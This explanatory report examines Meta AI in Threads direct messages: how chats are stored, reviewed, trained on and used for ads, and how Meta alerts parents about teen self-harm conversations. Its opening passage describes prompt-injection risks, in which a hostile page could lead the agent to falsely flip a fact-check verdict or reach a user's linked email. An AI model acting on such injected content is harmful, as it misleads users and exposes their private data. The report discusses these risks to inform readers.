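These figures don't directly measure the risk for Threads. Meta and GraySwan mostly tested whether an attacker could make an agent do something harmful, such as transfer money or leak private data. Changing a verdict from "false" to "true" is a smaller request, and might be harder to detect because the answer would look normal. But Meta tested the model without the safeguards it adds to its products, so the complete system should be harder to attack.

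The potential harm also depends on what Meta AI can access from the Threads inbox. If it can only read and reply, the worst likely result is a wrong or malicious answer. On the website, Willison found a tool for linking Gmail and Outlook accounts. Meta's April report said that attacks through such connected services did not apply to its product at the time, but in July Meta said that they did. There is no public evidence that these connections work in Threads DMs, but if they do, an attacker could use a hostile page to try to access a user's email.

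### What other readers miss

Meta AI explains only to the user that the ban covers one park, so other people who read the post don't see the correction. Other readers could have seen the answer if the user had tagged Grok on X, or @meta.ai in one of the five countries with the public test.

*Asking Grok* (2026) examined 69,157 posts that X users had asked Grok about. Only 3,381, or 4.9%, received at least one Community Note, a short correction or explanation written by volunteers. Some of those notes may never have appeared to ordinary readers, because X displays a note only after enough contributors rate it as helpful. For most of the posts, then, Grok's public reply may have been the nearest thing to a visible correction.

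However, *Fact-check?* describes a study of 169,137 exchanges with Grok, apparently part of the same research, which found that the chatbot's public answers often reached only small audiences. The answers appear beneath the question, which may be far down in the replies. If the question moved to a private chat, the public would often lose less than the post's popularity might suggest.

Privacy also has some advantages. *Fact-check?* notes that some people tag Grok to mock a poster rather than to learn anything. People have less reason to do this when nobody is watching. If Meta AI gets the dog ban wrong, a private answer misleads one person instead of everyone who opens the conversation.

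Nobody else can correct a private answer, which may be the bigger loss. Users can copy a useful answer into a public reply, but those who were embarrassed to ask in public may not want to.

Meta could recover some of the public benefit without revealing who asked by alerting the volunteers who write Community Notes when thousands of people privately question the same post. Meta introduced Community Notes on Threads in the United States in 2025. X already lets users request notes on posts they doubt. Meta does not appear to have announced a link between its assistant and Community Notes.

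Private answers are also much harder to study. Researchers could count Grok's fact-checks and compare them with professionals' work because people had asked for them in public. To do the same for Threads DMs, they would need data from Meta or users willing to share their chats. Outsiders can send Meta AI test questions, but they can't see which posts people ask about or how often the answers they get are wrong.

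## What happens to the messages

Meta presented the DM feature as a way to question its assistant without sharing the conversation publicly, and The Next Web told readers they could chat with it "privately". Here, "privately" means that other users can't see the chat. Meta can almost certainly read the messages and almost certainly uses them for more than writing an answer, though someone with an embarrassing question may assume otherwise.

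### What other users can see

A one-to-one chat with Meta AI appears in the inbox of the person who started it, so other Threads users don't see the questions or answers.

Meta trains its models on people's conversations with them, so there is a small risk that something from the chat will surface elsewhere. Clark, one of Meta's product directors, writes in the post *Privacy Matters* that the company tunes the models to "limit the possibility" that private information from one person will appear in answers to another. Some risk remains, but Meta generally trains its models on trillions of tokens, and a message that appears once among them is unlikely to be reproduced word for word.

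On two other Meta apps, Instagram and Messenger, parents who supervise a teenager can see the topics of the teenager's recent AI chats but not the messages, according to Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*.

### Why Meta can read the chat

Dawn's *Instagram terminates end-to-end encryption on DMs citing 'lack of use'* (2026) defines end-to-end encryption as a system that lets only the sending and receiving devices view a message. The sender's phone scrambles the text, and only the recipient's device has the key to unscramble it, so the company that carries the message can't read it.

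End-to-end encryption works when two people write to each other. But when someone writes to Meta AI, Meta is effectively the recipient, because the language model needs readable text and normally runs on servers that Meta controls. Encrypting the connection to those servers would keep out an eavesdropper on a café's Wi-Fi, but not Meta. In a related product, Meta tells people who message a business that uses its AI that both the business and Meta can see the chat.

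Messages between people also lacked end-to-end encryption when Threads launched DMs, The Week's *Meta rolls out Threads DMs to all users, minus end-to-end encryption* (2025) reported. Emily Dalton Smith, the app's vice-president of product, said at the time that encryption was "less core to the experience" because Threads DMs were about connecting directly and discussing whatever was happening now.

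That argument is reasonable for a chat about last night's match, but less convincing for an inbox where people can now ask an assistant about their debts. However, ordinary end-to-end encryption would not have hidden those questions from Meta. Meta may also have had a practical reason to leave encryption out. It said it would try to detect harmful messages and spam in Threads DMs and move them to a hidden folder, which is easier if its systems can read the messages.

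### WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram

WhatsApp offers the strongest protection, encrypting messages between people end to end. But if one of them tags Meta AI in the conversation, that exchange loses the protection and Meta can use it for training, according to TagTeam's *What WhatsApp's "Advanced Chat Privacy" Really Does*. People still miss this distinction. In November 2026, *WhatsApp AI chats are not all end-to-end encrypted*, an article in the Indian newspaper Madhyamam, warned users to be careful about sharing secrets with the assistant.

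Since May 2026, WhatsApp users have had an alternative called Incognito Chat, which Meta announced the day after announcing the public @meta.ai test on Threads. Reuters' *Meta to launch 'Incognito Chat' for private AI conversations on WhatsApp* (2026) reported Meta's promise that it would not save these conversations or be able to see them, and that messages would disappear by default. The feature also works in the Meta AI app, according to Digital Watch's *Meta unveils Incognito Chat for private AI conversations*.

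Incognito Chat relies on a system called Private Processing, in which the model processes the question in a secure environment that Meta says it can't access. Users have to trust that Meta has built the system as described, whereas in an ordinary encrypted chat no company server needs access to the readable text. Meta has published a technical paper on the design so that outsiders can examine it, according to The Next Web's *Meta launches Incognito Chat on WhatsApp*.

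A Threads user who wants to keep a question from Meta could paste the text of a post into Incognito Chat. Quartz (2026) reported that the feature accepted only text at launch, so this would not have worked then for a photo such as the "No dogs" sign.

Messenger also encrypts personal messages end to end by default, but Meta doesn't count a chat with its assistant as personal. In *Connect with confidence*, an undated page on the Messenger website, Meta promises not to use the content of personal messages to personalise ads, but excludes several kinds of message from the definition, including those that people exchange with Meta AI.

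On Instagram, by contrast, Meta removed the option to encrypt DMs end to end on 8 May 2026. Gioino (2026) had reported the change in March in *Your Instagram DMs are no longer encrypted*. Instagram can now access the content of DMs, including images and voice notes, according to Help Net Security's *Instagram messaging encryption removed, and privacy advocates are pushing back*.

Meta said it removed encryption because very few people had turned it on. Sifaoui (2026) replied in *Built to fail* that Instagram had left it off by default and offered it only in some regions, so low use was predictable. This is a good reason not to treat low use as proof that people didn't want encryption. The removal probably changed little for chats with Meta AI, though, since Meta was already the recipient.

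Whether Messenger and Instagram now have something like Incognito Chat is less certain. Fried (2026), in *Meta's new motto*, reported in September that Meta's private AI options had spread from WhatsApp to other apps, but did not name the apps. Mark Zuckerberg had promised in August that people should have a "fully private mode" for personal agents that even Meta could not look into. Fried cautioned that some privacy changes for Muse, Meta's personal agent, did not extend to people using Meta AI through Facebook, Instagram or the Meta AI app. Meta does not appear to have announced an incognito mode for Threads.

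### What Meta keeps and how it uses it

Most of what Meta has published about how it handles AI chats concerns the assistant in general. Clark's post dates from the launch of Meta AI in 2023, though Meta updated part of it in November 2025. Clark says the AI may retain what people write so that it can personalise its responses, but he gives no time limit.

Meta also uses the chats to improve its AI, including by training new models. Both software and people review the chats. Clark says this review helps stop models from revealing personal information and improves their performance. A stranger working for Meta could therefore read a question the user was too embarrassed to ask in public. Meta doesn't say what share of chats people review, but given the number of users, it is probably very small.

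If the assistant can't answer a question itself, Meta may also send the message to "select partners," along with general information such as the user's region. Clark gives search providers as an example. In the dog ban case, a search company might receive the question about the park without learning who asked it, unless the user had included their name.

Meta says on the same help page, which it wrote for the Meta AI app and website, that the assistant also uses people's location, age, gender and interests to tailor its answers. If this applies on Threads too, Meta AI may already be able to tell roughly which park is near the user's home.

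Open Terms Archive, a project that records changes to companies' terms, compared Meta's privacy policies from before and after December 2025. Naidu (2025) reports in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* that Facebook's policy now covers people's prompts, the responses, the actions they request and their feedback. Meta may use this material for security, analytics and research, and may share it with others, including law enforcement. Meta also deleted an assurance that it would not give third parties identifying details, such as a username, unless the user had put them in a message. The deletion doesn't show that Meta has started sharing such details.

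According to Clark, people can delete what they have shared by typing "/reset-ai" in a chat with the assistant on Messenger, Instagram or WhatsApp. He doesn't mention Threads, so it's unclear whether the command works there. Deleting a message is more useful before Meta trains on it, because removing a stored chat doesn't by itself change a model already trained on it.

Meta lets people opt out of AI training in some newer products. Training is on by default in Muse, but users can turn it off. *How to stop Meta training its AI models* (Bell, September 2026) describes a training setting for photos and videos from Meta's smart glasses. That setting also affects whether workers can review them. There is no evidence that either setting covers chats in the Threads inbox.

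### Do these rules cover Threads?

Meta's page on training data very probably covers Threads chats with Meta AI. It includes people's interactions with "AI at Meta", Meta's term for all its generative AI features, including Meta AI, across its products. The same page names public posts on Instagram and Facebook as training data without mentioning posts on Threads, but Meta often leaves Threads out when it lists its apps, and the omission is not good evidence that Threads is exempt. Nor is the omission of Threads from Clark's instructions for deleting chats, which Clark wrote nearly three years before the assistant reached the Threads inbox.

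The evidence in Threads' own documents is weaker than it looks, though it appears more direct. ConductAtlas, a company that tracks policy changes, flagged a new notice on 23 April in its record *Threads — Threads Privacy Policy* (2026). According to the notice, Meta would use people's interactions with AIs to improve its AI. ConductAtlas concluded that Meta could now train on anything people say to AI tools on Threads. In June it found a similar notice on another page, which it recorded in *Threads — Threads Terms of Use* (2026).

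Both notices came with an offer to chat with Meta's AI support assistant, which helps people with account problems. In April the notice was at the bottom of the page. Meta's *Control your privacy on Messenger*, an ordinary help page, ends with the same offer. Meta therefore probably added a standard footer to its help pages, some of which contain legal documents, rather than rewriting the rules for Threads. ConductAtlas may still be right about what Meta can do with Threads chats, but Meta's general pages are better evidence for it.

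### When a user shares a friend's message

Suppose Lena tells her friend Omar in a Threads DM that she plans to quit her job and move to Lisbon. Omar pastes her message into his chat with Meta AI and asks for help with a reply.

Meta's promise not to train its AI on private messages between friends covered Lena's text until Omar shared it with the assistant. The promise has an exception for messages that someone in the chat chooses to share with the AI, a clarification Meta added to Clark's post in November 2025. The exception applies even if Lena doesn't agree. Her message is now part of Omar's conversation with the assistant, which Meta may keep, review and use for training.

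Meta may also treat the message as information about Lena. *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) reports that Instagram's policy allows it to collect what other people tell its AI about a user, including messages they share. It is unknown whether Meta would connect Omar's pasted text to Lena's account, though this would be harder if he left out her name.

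Lena could have done more to prevent this in Meta's other apps. Messenger has a setting for each chat that controls whether participants can use AI features that send messages to Meta AI. Sharing is on by default, according to the data-removal company DeleteMe. WhatsApp has a comparable option, Advanced Chat Privacy, which is off by default. It is unclear whether Threads has an equivalent. These settings only disable features inside the app, so Omar could still copy the text by hand or take a screenshot.

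Once Omar has pasted Lena's DM into a chat with Meta AI, her best option is to ask him to delete that chat. Deleting her original DM would probably not affect the pasted copy. But she would first have to find out that he had pasted it, and Meta has not said that it notifies people when their messages are shared this way.

### How AI chats shape the feed and ads

On 1 October 2025 Meta announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose some of the posts and ads they see. It began notifying users on 7 October, and the policy took effect on 16 December. For example, if someone chats with Meta AI about hiking, Meta may infer that they are interested in it, just as it would if they had liked a page about hiking, and then show them hiking groups, friends' posts about trails or ads for boots (Meta, 2025).

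The policy covers both text and voice chats. Under it, asking about a Threads post could have much the same effect as liking it. Someone who asks whether the council has banned dogs from a park might start to see ads for dog food, even if they only wanted to avoid dogs. Meta hasn't described how it distinguishes an interest in a subject from a wish to check a claim about it.

Roytburg (2025) reported that users could keep their AI chats from influencing ads only by not using Meta AI. Meta pointed to Ads Preferences and its feed controls, which let people adjust what they see after Meta has drawn conclusions from their chats.

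Meta says it doesn't show people ads based on conversations about subjects such as religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership. Its wording covers ads but not recommended posts, and it doesn't rule out training on the same conversations. Debt, divorce and plans to quit a job aren't on the list, though the words "such as" leave room for topics Meta doesn't name.

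The exclusion also depends on Meta recognising what a conversation is about. If a user asks Meta AI to explain a post about a new cancer drug, the topic is clearly health. But Meta could treat a question about wheelchair-friendly hotels as being about travel, even though it may reveal something about the user's health.

Meta combines information from accounts that a user has added to the same Accounts Center, the tool for connecting Meta accounts, so an AI chat in one app can affect what the user sees in another. If someone hasn't added their WhatsApp account, their AI chats on WhatsApp won't shape what they see on Instagram. Threads users who signed up through Instagram have probably connected the two already, so a question to Meta AI in the Threads inbox could influence their Instagram feed.

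### Where the policy applies

Meta originally said it was introducing the policy "in most regions" and hoped to extend it everywhere. It didn't list the exceptions in its announcement. The Deep View, a technology newsletter, reported that the EU, the UK and South Korea were excluded because of their privacy laws.

Some exceptions seem to have still applied in 2026. Meta still says on the assistant's help page that it can use AI chats to personalise content and ads "depending on your region". The page describes the assistant's Instant and Thinking modes, so this version is very likely from April 2026 or later. But it doesn't name the regions, so Meta could have started using the chats this way in one of the three without changing the sentence.

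Meta has also begun using data from outside businesses, such as what someone does on a shop's website, to personalise its AI's answers. According to Neowin's *Meta will now use data from outside businesses to personalize AI responses*, the places Meta left out at launch included the European region, the UK and Brazil. Users elsewhere can turn off this personalisation with the "Activity from other businesses" setting, but Meta still receives the data and can use it to train its products.

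It is unclear whether any regulator or court has ruled on the personalisation policy itself. Meta's help page doesn't mention a ruling, but it is mainly a guide to using the assistant and might well leave one out. The regional exceptions suggest that Meta expected legal trouble in those places, but they aren't evidence that a regulator ordered it to stop.

Meta's help page sets regional limits on using AI chats to personalise content and ads, but it gives no such limit on using them to improve Meta's AI. In Europe, a user in Madrid might therefore see no ads based on a chat with Meta AI, while Meta still trained on it.

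### Who can object

People in the EU and UK can ask Meta not to use their information for its AI. The request form is in the privacy settings, and users have to explain why they object. *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object* (Cole, 2026) cited two Instagram users who described the process and said Meta had approved their requests. When Cole made her own US account appear to be in London, she found the option, but the form returned an error saying it was available only in certain regions. A similar attempt from Belgium also failed. Meta may check where someone created their account rather than where they are.

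Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, consent is one of several legal grounds a company can rely on to use personal data, so Cole overstates the law in writing that it requires explicit consent. The right to object matters most when a company relies on another ground, such as its "legitimate interests". This is why Europeans may have to fill in a form to stop Meta from using their data, instead of Meta having to ask them first.

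The United States has no federal law on privacy and AI training, so its residents lack the standard right to opt out that people have in the UK, Switzerland and South Korea, according to PolitiFact.

Even in Europe, it is unclear what an objection does for a Threads chat. Cole selected Instagram in the form and did not test Threads. The option she found refers to "my information for Meta AI", which could include chats with the assistant as well as public posts. Lena could object from her own account, but her message is now in Omar's chat, and Meta might not find a copy that he had pasted without her name.

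### The rumour that Meta reads every DM

In late 2025 many people believed the December policy was much broader than it was. A message that spread on Instagram and Threads began, "Meta will start reading your DMs on December 16", and claimed that Meta would feed every conversation, photo and voice message into AI. It received more than 100,000 likes, according to BetaNews' *No, Meta is not going to use your DMs to train AI*.

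The claim was wrong about the policy, which concerned people's conversations with Meta's AI features. Social Media Today reported that a spokesperson told the fact-checking site Snopes the update wasn't "about DMs at all". Meta said it did not train its AI on private messages with friends and family "unless you or someone in the chat chooses to share those messages", and that this rule was not new.

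Meta's reply covers how it uses messages but doesn't address whether it can read them. End-to-end encryption prevents Meta from reading personal messages on WhatsApp, but Threads messaging launched without it, so users have to trust Meta to use their messages only as it says it does. The rumour was false, but people had reason to worry about Meta's access to their Threads DMs.

The exception for shared messages has also mattered more on Threads since July 2026, because the assistant is now in the same inbox as people's conversations. In 2025, a Threads user who wanted Meta AI's advice on a friend's DM had to share it with the assistant in another app.

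A version of the rumour returned in the autumn of 2026, this time warning that an AI would have access to all of a user's WhatsApp conversations from 3 October. Carballeda (2026), in *Non Meta IA ne va pas se mettre à lire vos messages*, called it fake news and pointed out that the assistant was already available on WhatsApp. But he answered "yes and no" to the question of whether it could read people's messages.

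## Teenagers and conversations about self-harm

It is unclear whether anyone under 18 can message Meta AI on Threads. Direct messaging was limited to adults at first, and Meta does not appear to have announced a change. Teenagers can use the rest of Threads, though a parent or guardian has to agree to the terms for them, according to ConductAtlas.

The Threads inbox and its assistant are probably still for adults only, though no public source settles the question. *Support your teen with supervision*, Meta's guide to its parental tools, explains how parents can see whom a teenager messages on Messenger and help manage who can contact them. Its answers about Threads cover follows, blocks, privacy settings and time limits, but not messages. This would make sense if teenagers had no Threads inbox, though Meta may have just left it out.

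Teenagers can still talk to Meta AI on Instagram and Facebook, so they could ask there about a Threads post. An age limit also works only if Meta knows the user's age. A 15-year-old who registered as an adult could use the Threads inbox, and probably wouldn't get the protections Meta gives to accounts it recognises as teenagers'.

### How Meta alerts a parent

On 16 July 2026, eleven days before Meta AI reached Threads DMs, Meta began alerting some parents when a teenager's chat with the assistant suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm (Najib and Dunn, 2026, *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide*). Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026) describes the system most fully.

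In an invented example, Nadia is a 16-year-old in Manchester whose father supervises her Instagram account. One night she tells Meta AI that she has been thinking about hurting herself.

Meta AI should first respond to Nadia herself. It directs teenagers in her position to crisis helplines and encourages them to contact a parent or another trusted adult, such as a counsellor. It already did this before Meta introduced the alerts.

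Meta built a separate AI system to look for conversations that may warrant an alert, and worked with parents and experts to decide which conversations should count. It wants the system to catch clear references to self-harm, "even if that reference is subtle". It is hard for a reference to be both clear and subtle, and Meta does not list the signals the system uses, so outsiders can't tell where the threshold is.

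If the system flags Nadia's chat, a person reviews it before any alert goes to her father. If her intent is ambiguous, Meta will still alert him, because it would rather send some unnecessary alerts than miss a real danger. Meta says people will review every flagged chat while it improves its detection, which suggests it may later drop the human check.

Her father then receives the alert, along with expert advice on how to talk to her. Meta has not described the alert in detail, but it probably resembles an older one about Instagram searches, which the company explained in *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026). Parents get the search alert in the app and by email, text or WhatsApp. Tapping the notification opens a full-screen message explaining that their teenager has repeatedly searched for terms associated with suicide or self-harm.

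Nadia's father probably won't see what she wrote, because Meta tells parents that supervision doesn't show them conversations with the assistant. But he may get an alert after a single chat. Search alerts require several attempts within a short time, but Meta mentions no such minimum for alerts about conversations.

It is also unclear whether Nadia would know that her father had received an alert. Meta notified supervised teenagers before it introduced the search alerts, but that notice would not tell her whether a particular chat had triggered an alert.

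Meta is also building a way to contact emergency services when someone's conversation with Meta AI suggests an imminent risk of suicide. This measure is the most relevant to the Threads inbox because it would also cover adults, but it was still a plan in July. Meta already contacts emergency services about posts on Facebook and Instagram, and made more than 19,000 such referrals in 2025.

### Which countries and apps have the alerts

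The chat alerts started in the United States, the UK, Australia and Canada, for parents using Instagram's supervision tools. Capital Brief reported that in Australia they cover only users aged 16 and 17. Meta promised to offer the alerts worldwide by the end of 2026. That deadline looks achievable, because Meta launched its search alerts in the same four countries and took a little over five months to make them global.

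Threads doesn't appear in the published lists of apps. In July, The News International's *Meta to alert parents if teens discuss self-harm with AI* (2026) listed Instagram, Facebook and Meta Horizon, Meta's virtual reality platform. *Meta will now alert parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for self-harm content* (Bell, 2026) reported that Meta extended the search alerts to Facebook on 29 October. The same day, Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026) described the alerts as covering Instagram, Facebook and Meta AI.

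"Meta AI" could mean the assistant in every app or only the one in the Meta AI app. Meta may also have seen no reason to name Threads if teenagers can't use the inbox there. The Next Web mentioned the alerts in its report on the Threads launch, but that isn't evidence that they work in Threads DMs.

### What the alerts can miss or get wrong

The biggest gap is probably in families that don't use supervision. Both the parent and the teenager have to agree to it, and only one parent or guardian can supervise each account. Teenagers can also end supervision, although Meta notifies the parent immediately if they do. If Nadia had no supervising parent, Meta AI would still give her a helpline number, but nobody at home would get an alert.

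Shared posts also make risk harder to detect, which matters for an assistant designed to discuss them. A teenager might send Meta AI a stranger's post about wanting to die and add only "this is me". If the detection system checks only the words the teenager typed, it will miss the warning. Another teenager might send a similar post by a friend and ask how to help. An alert would then worry that teenager's parents, and the friend's parents would not be told.

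Even an accurate system would produce many false alarms, because most teenagers aren't at risk at any given time. Suppose 100 of 100,000 supervised teenagers were at risk. A system that caught 90 of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would flag 1,089 teenagers, and only about 8% of the flags would be correct. These numbers are invented, but they show why it makes sense for people to check the flags before Meta contacts parents.

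In February Meta acknowledged that too many unnecessary search alerts could make the alerts less useful overall. It has not given error rates for the chat alerts or said how long the human review takes. If the review delays an alert until the next morning, a parent may be too late to help a teenager who was in danger the night before.

### What else parents can control

Teenagers' accounts start with a "13+" setting that also applies to Meta AI. Meta trains the assistant not to have sexual or romantic conversations with teenagers or give them recipes for alcoholic drinks. Since July, parents have been able to apply a stricter setting, Limited Content, which makes Meta AI decline a broader range of prompts. Teenagers get a notification when a parent does this and need the parent's approval to change it back.

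Meta shows supervising parents lists of chat topics with general labels, such as school, travel or "health and well-being". Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* that Meta brought these lists to the Meta AI app in October. Supervision also covers conversations through Meta's AI glasses. A list of topics is a poor substitute for an alert, because "health and well-being" could refer to a sprained ankle or a panic attack.

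Threads has its own parental supervision tools. Meta announced them in July in *New Parental Supervision Tools Coming To Threads* (2026) and said they would reach the United States the following week. Parents can see how much time a teenager spends on Threads, set a daily limit, and restrict or block the app at night. They can also control who tags the teenager in posts and manage some privacy and content settings.

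Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Threads allows parents to see who their teens have blocked* that in October Meta gave parents a list of the accounts their teenager has blocked. He writes that the supervision tools launched in September, first in the Asia-Pacific region, but this conflicts with Meta's July announcement. The tools probably reached that region in September. He reports that Meta had expanded them to all regions by mid-October.

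None of the Threads tools that Meta describes deals specifically with Meta AI. If teenagers have access to the inbox, a parent who blocks Threads overnight would also block the assistant there. That might help a teenager sleep, but it could also remove a source of helpline numbers when other people are asleep.

MediaPost's *Threads To Launch Parental Tools As Meta Faces Regulatory Pressures* (2026) noted allegations that such tools could have little impact on teenagers' use of social media. Even if this is true of time limits, an alert about self-harm could be worthwhile without changing how long teenagers spend on Threads.

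### What led to the new rules

In August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's rules for its AI had allowed chatbots to have "sensual" chats with children and give false medical information, according to Dawn's *Meta expands ‘teen accounts’ to Facebook and Messenger*. This was more serious than a chatbot occasionally ignoring its instructions, because the rules themselves allowed it. The current 13+ setting is meant to prevent sexual and romantic conversations with teenagers.

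In October 2025 Meta announced new parental controls for its AI characters, which are chatbots with invented personalities. Fortune (2025) reported that parents could turn off chats with all the characters or block particular ones once the controls were available. Parents would also get information about what their children discussed, but not the full chats. According to Asianet Newsable, Meta planned to introduce the controls first on Instagram in early 2026, in English, in the four countries that later received the first self-harm alerts.

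By then chatbots were under scrutiny, and plaintiffs in some lawsuits claimed that they had driven children to suicide. Fortune also cited a study by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's use of media, which found that more than 70% of teenagers had used AI companions and half used them regularly. Meta AI is a general assistant rather than a companion, but a teenager could confide in either.

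Much of the official pressure on Meta has concerned social media more broadly. Meta announced the search alerts in February 2026, during two trials over harms to children, according to Associated Press' *Instagram says it will notify parents if teens ‘repeatedly’ search for terms* (2026). One trial was in New Mexico, and the other, in Los Angeles, concerned whether Meta's platforms deliberately addict and harm minors. In July, a week before the chat alerts began, the European Commission issued preliminary findings against Facebook and Instagram, Capital Brief reported.

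Australia has banned under-16s from having accounts on Threads, Instagram and Facebook since 10 December 2025. Meta therefore doesn't offer parental supervision for 13- to 15-year-olds there. If a 14-year-old gets around the ban, their parents can't use the tools that would alert them to a conversation about self-harm.

It is unclear how much this pressure influenced Meta. Child-safety experts had also asked for such measures, according to one expert Meta quoted in February. But because Meta faces trials and regulators, it has an obvious interest in announcing safety features, which is a good reason to look for evidence that they work.

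### How well does Meta AI respond to a teenager in distress?

Meta had more than 75 clinicians who specialise in teenagers' mental health review the assistant's answers to hundreds of prompts about suicide and self-harm. They assessed whether the answers were appropriate for teenagers, what worked well and what Meta could improve. Meta has published few results and doesn't say how many answers the clinicians considered appropriate.

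Meta says it is using the feedback to make sure that Meta AI acknowledges teenagers' feelings when it directs them to support, and doesn't end the conversation too abruptly. This suggests that some answers gave the right helpline but coldly, or left the teenager no way to continue the conversation.

Ji-yeon Lee, a psychologist whom Meta quotes in its announcement, praised the review for considering the wider conversation and appropriate follow-up as well as the immediate response. The wider conversation matters because a teenager may start with a question about a post and mention self-harm only later. However, a review of written answers can't show whether real teenagers then call a helpline or talk to an adult.

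Limited Content, a stricter setting that parents can choose, might also undermine the improvements. If it makes Meta AI refuse more prompts, a teenager who writes about feeling hopeless could get the kind of abrupt response that Meta is trying to avoid. Meta may have made an exception for people in distress, but it doesn't mention one.

### Should a parent be told?

An alert is most valuable when the danger is real and the parent can help. Nadia's father could stay with her that night and take her to a doctor in the morning, which a chatbot can't do. Larry Magid, head of the online safety organisation ConnectSafely, says he advocated for the alerts because parents need to know if their child may be at risk. He also believes teenagers have a right to privacy, as he explains in ConnectSafely's *Meta Expands AI Safety Features to Help Protect Teens at Risk* (2026). He thinks Meta has struck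 the right balance.

But some teenagers ask a chatbot because they can't talk to their parents. If Nadia were afraid of her father, an alert could put her in more danger, and a reviewer who saw only the flagged chat might not realise this. Other teenagers may stop mentioning self-harm to Meta AI once they know about the alerts. Their parents would then get no alert, and the teenagers might not get the helpline number.

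Nadia agreed to supervision and can end it, which makes the alerts easier to justify than secret monitoring. But she may have agreed because her father insisted, and he would find out at once if she withdrew. She may also have been thinking about screen time when she agreed, not about what she might later tell an AI.

Alerting parents without sharing the conversation is a reasonable compromise when the risk is clear. It is harder to defend in ambiguous cases, where the teenager may only be asking about a friend or a novel. Meta could reduce the harm by letting teenagers who don't feel safe telling a parent choose another trusted adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, to receive the alert.

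## What Meta gains by putting the assistant in its apps

Meta makes almost all of its money from advertising. Ads brought in $59.4 billion of its $60.8 billion revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), the transcript of an investor call held two days after the assistant began reaching Threads DMs. A free assistant therefore has to justify its cost mostly by helping Meta sell ads.

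The commercial argument is that having Meta AI in the inbox keeps people in Threads. Someone reads the post about the dog ban, wonders whether it is true, and asks Meta AI instead of opening ChatGPT or Google's Gemini. They then return to the feed, spend more time on Threads and see more ads. Meta also learns something about their interests from the question, which helps it choose the next posts and ads. All of this is plausible, but Meta has published very little evidence for it.

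### From a question to an ad

*Threads users can now chat with Meta AI in their DMs* (2026), Ammon News' reprint of TechCrunch's launch report, described the feature as a way to keep users within Meta's "ecosystem" and discourage them from using ChatGPT or Gemini. This claim comes from the journalist, not from Meta's launch statement.

However, Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, made a similar point to investors on the July call. She said Meta's "distribution advantages" would let it serve useful AI products to its 3.6 billion users "regardless of whether our models are on the frontier". She was explaining Meta's spending on data centres and did not mention the Threads inbox, but her reasoning fits the feature well because an assistant that is already in the app may not need to be the best one.

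In Threads, the assistant only saves people from having to copy a post or take a screenshot. That may be enough for an idle question about a dog ban, but it matters less to someone who already pays for ChatGPT or wants an assistant that remembers their earlier chats. Some people will also ask Meta AI questions they would not otherwise have asked anyone, and those questions don't reduce the use of ChatGPT.

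It is less obvious that the assistant increases the time people spend on Threads. Reading one answer takes less time than reading fifty replies to find out whether the ban is real, so a good assistant could shorten visits. But it could also make Threads more useful and bring people back more often.

Meta's reported gains in time spent have other explanations. Li said time spent on Instagram had grown by double digits in a year, largely because of better recommendations. BitcoinMiningStock's *Meta Platforms, Inc. Q3 FY2025 Earnings Call*, a partly AI-written summary, reports a 10% rise in time spent on Threads in one quarter of 2025 and also credits changes to ranking. That rise came well before Meta AI arrived on Threads.

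Meta can probably tell whether people who message Meta AI on Threads stay longer because of it, since it can detect small changes in use on Instagram. On the July call, Li reported that one change to Instagram's ranking had increased sessions by 0.15%.

The value of the chats for advertising is also unknown. When Meta announced that it would use them to personalise ads, PPC Land noted that the company didn't estimate the improvement or explain how much weight a chat would carry compared with a like. Li did report gains for Facebook ads in July of 8.3% in clicks and 15.7% in conversions, such as purchases. She attributed them to several improved models that analyse people's activity and rank ads. She did not say whether that activity included chats with Meta AI, so these figures don't show how much the chats are worth.

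PPC Land's report suggests that chats are valuable because they reveal what people intend to do. Someone who asks which hiking boots to buy is probably about to buy boots. Questions about Threads posts may be worth less. Meta already knows the user saw the post about the dog ban, and wanting to check the claim reveals little about what they will buy. Many questions about the news also concern politics or health, topics Meta says it doesn't use to target ads.

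### What an answer costs

Meta also has to pay for the computing power behind each answer. Dividing its quarterly ad revenue by 3.6 billion daily users gives about $16.50 per person, or 18 cents a day. This is a crude average across every app and country. Threads probably earns less per user, since Meta finished introducing ads there worldwide only in the second quarter of 2026. If the assistant adds a minute or two to someone's day, the extra ads will probably bring in very little, and the answers have to cost even less for Meta to profit.

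Computing power is also scarce. Mark Zuckerberg told investors that there was "nowhere near enough" of it to meet demand, and that other companies were offering to buy Meta's capacity for much more than Meta had paid. Each answer in Threads uses capacity that Meta could have sold or used to train a model. Meta hasn't published the cost of an answer, so outsiders can't tell whether the Threads feature makes or loses money.

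Meta may be willing to lose money on the assistant for a while. It has launched Meta One, a subscription with extra AI features, and Zuckerberg expects messaging apps to become more important as people start using several AI agents. Someone who gets used to asking Meta AI about posts might later pay for a subscription or let a Meta agent book a holiday. But this business is still small: non-advertising revenue from Meta's apps reached $1 billion in the second quarter, and most of its growth came from WhatsApp's paid messaging and subscriptions.

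### How many people use each assistant

Meta's last published total for Meta AI appears to be more than 1 billion monthly users, which PPC Land reported in October 2025. In July 2026 Zuckerberg said the number of people using the assistant each day had risen by 60% since Meta rebuilt it around Muse Spark, but he did not give the number. The 60% increase can't be applied to the monthly total, because daily use can grow a lot when the same people come back more often.

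OpenAI said in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, on 29 September, that it had 1.2 billion weekly users in total, which may include people who use only its other products and not ChatGPT. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said on 28 October 2026 that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier.

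Monthly and weekly user counts measure different things. Suppose an assistant has 100 users in a month, of whom 30 use it every day and 70 try it once, on days spread evenly over the month. Its monthly count is 100, but its count for a typical week is about 46. A rival with 46 weekly users could also have 100 monthly users, or many more who visit less often.

Weekly users also count as monthly users, so OpenAI must have at least 1.2 billion monthly users, more than the 1 billion that Meta and Alphabet have each said they passed. But Meta's and Alphabet's figures are both minimums, and Meta's is over a year old, so they don't establish who has the most users now.

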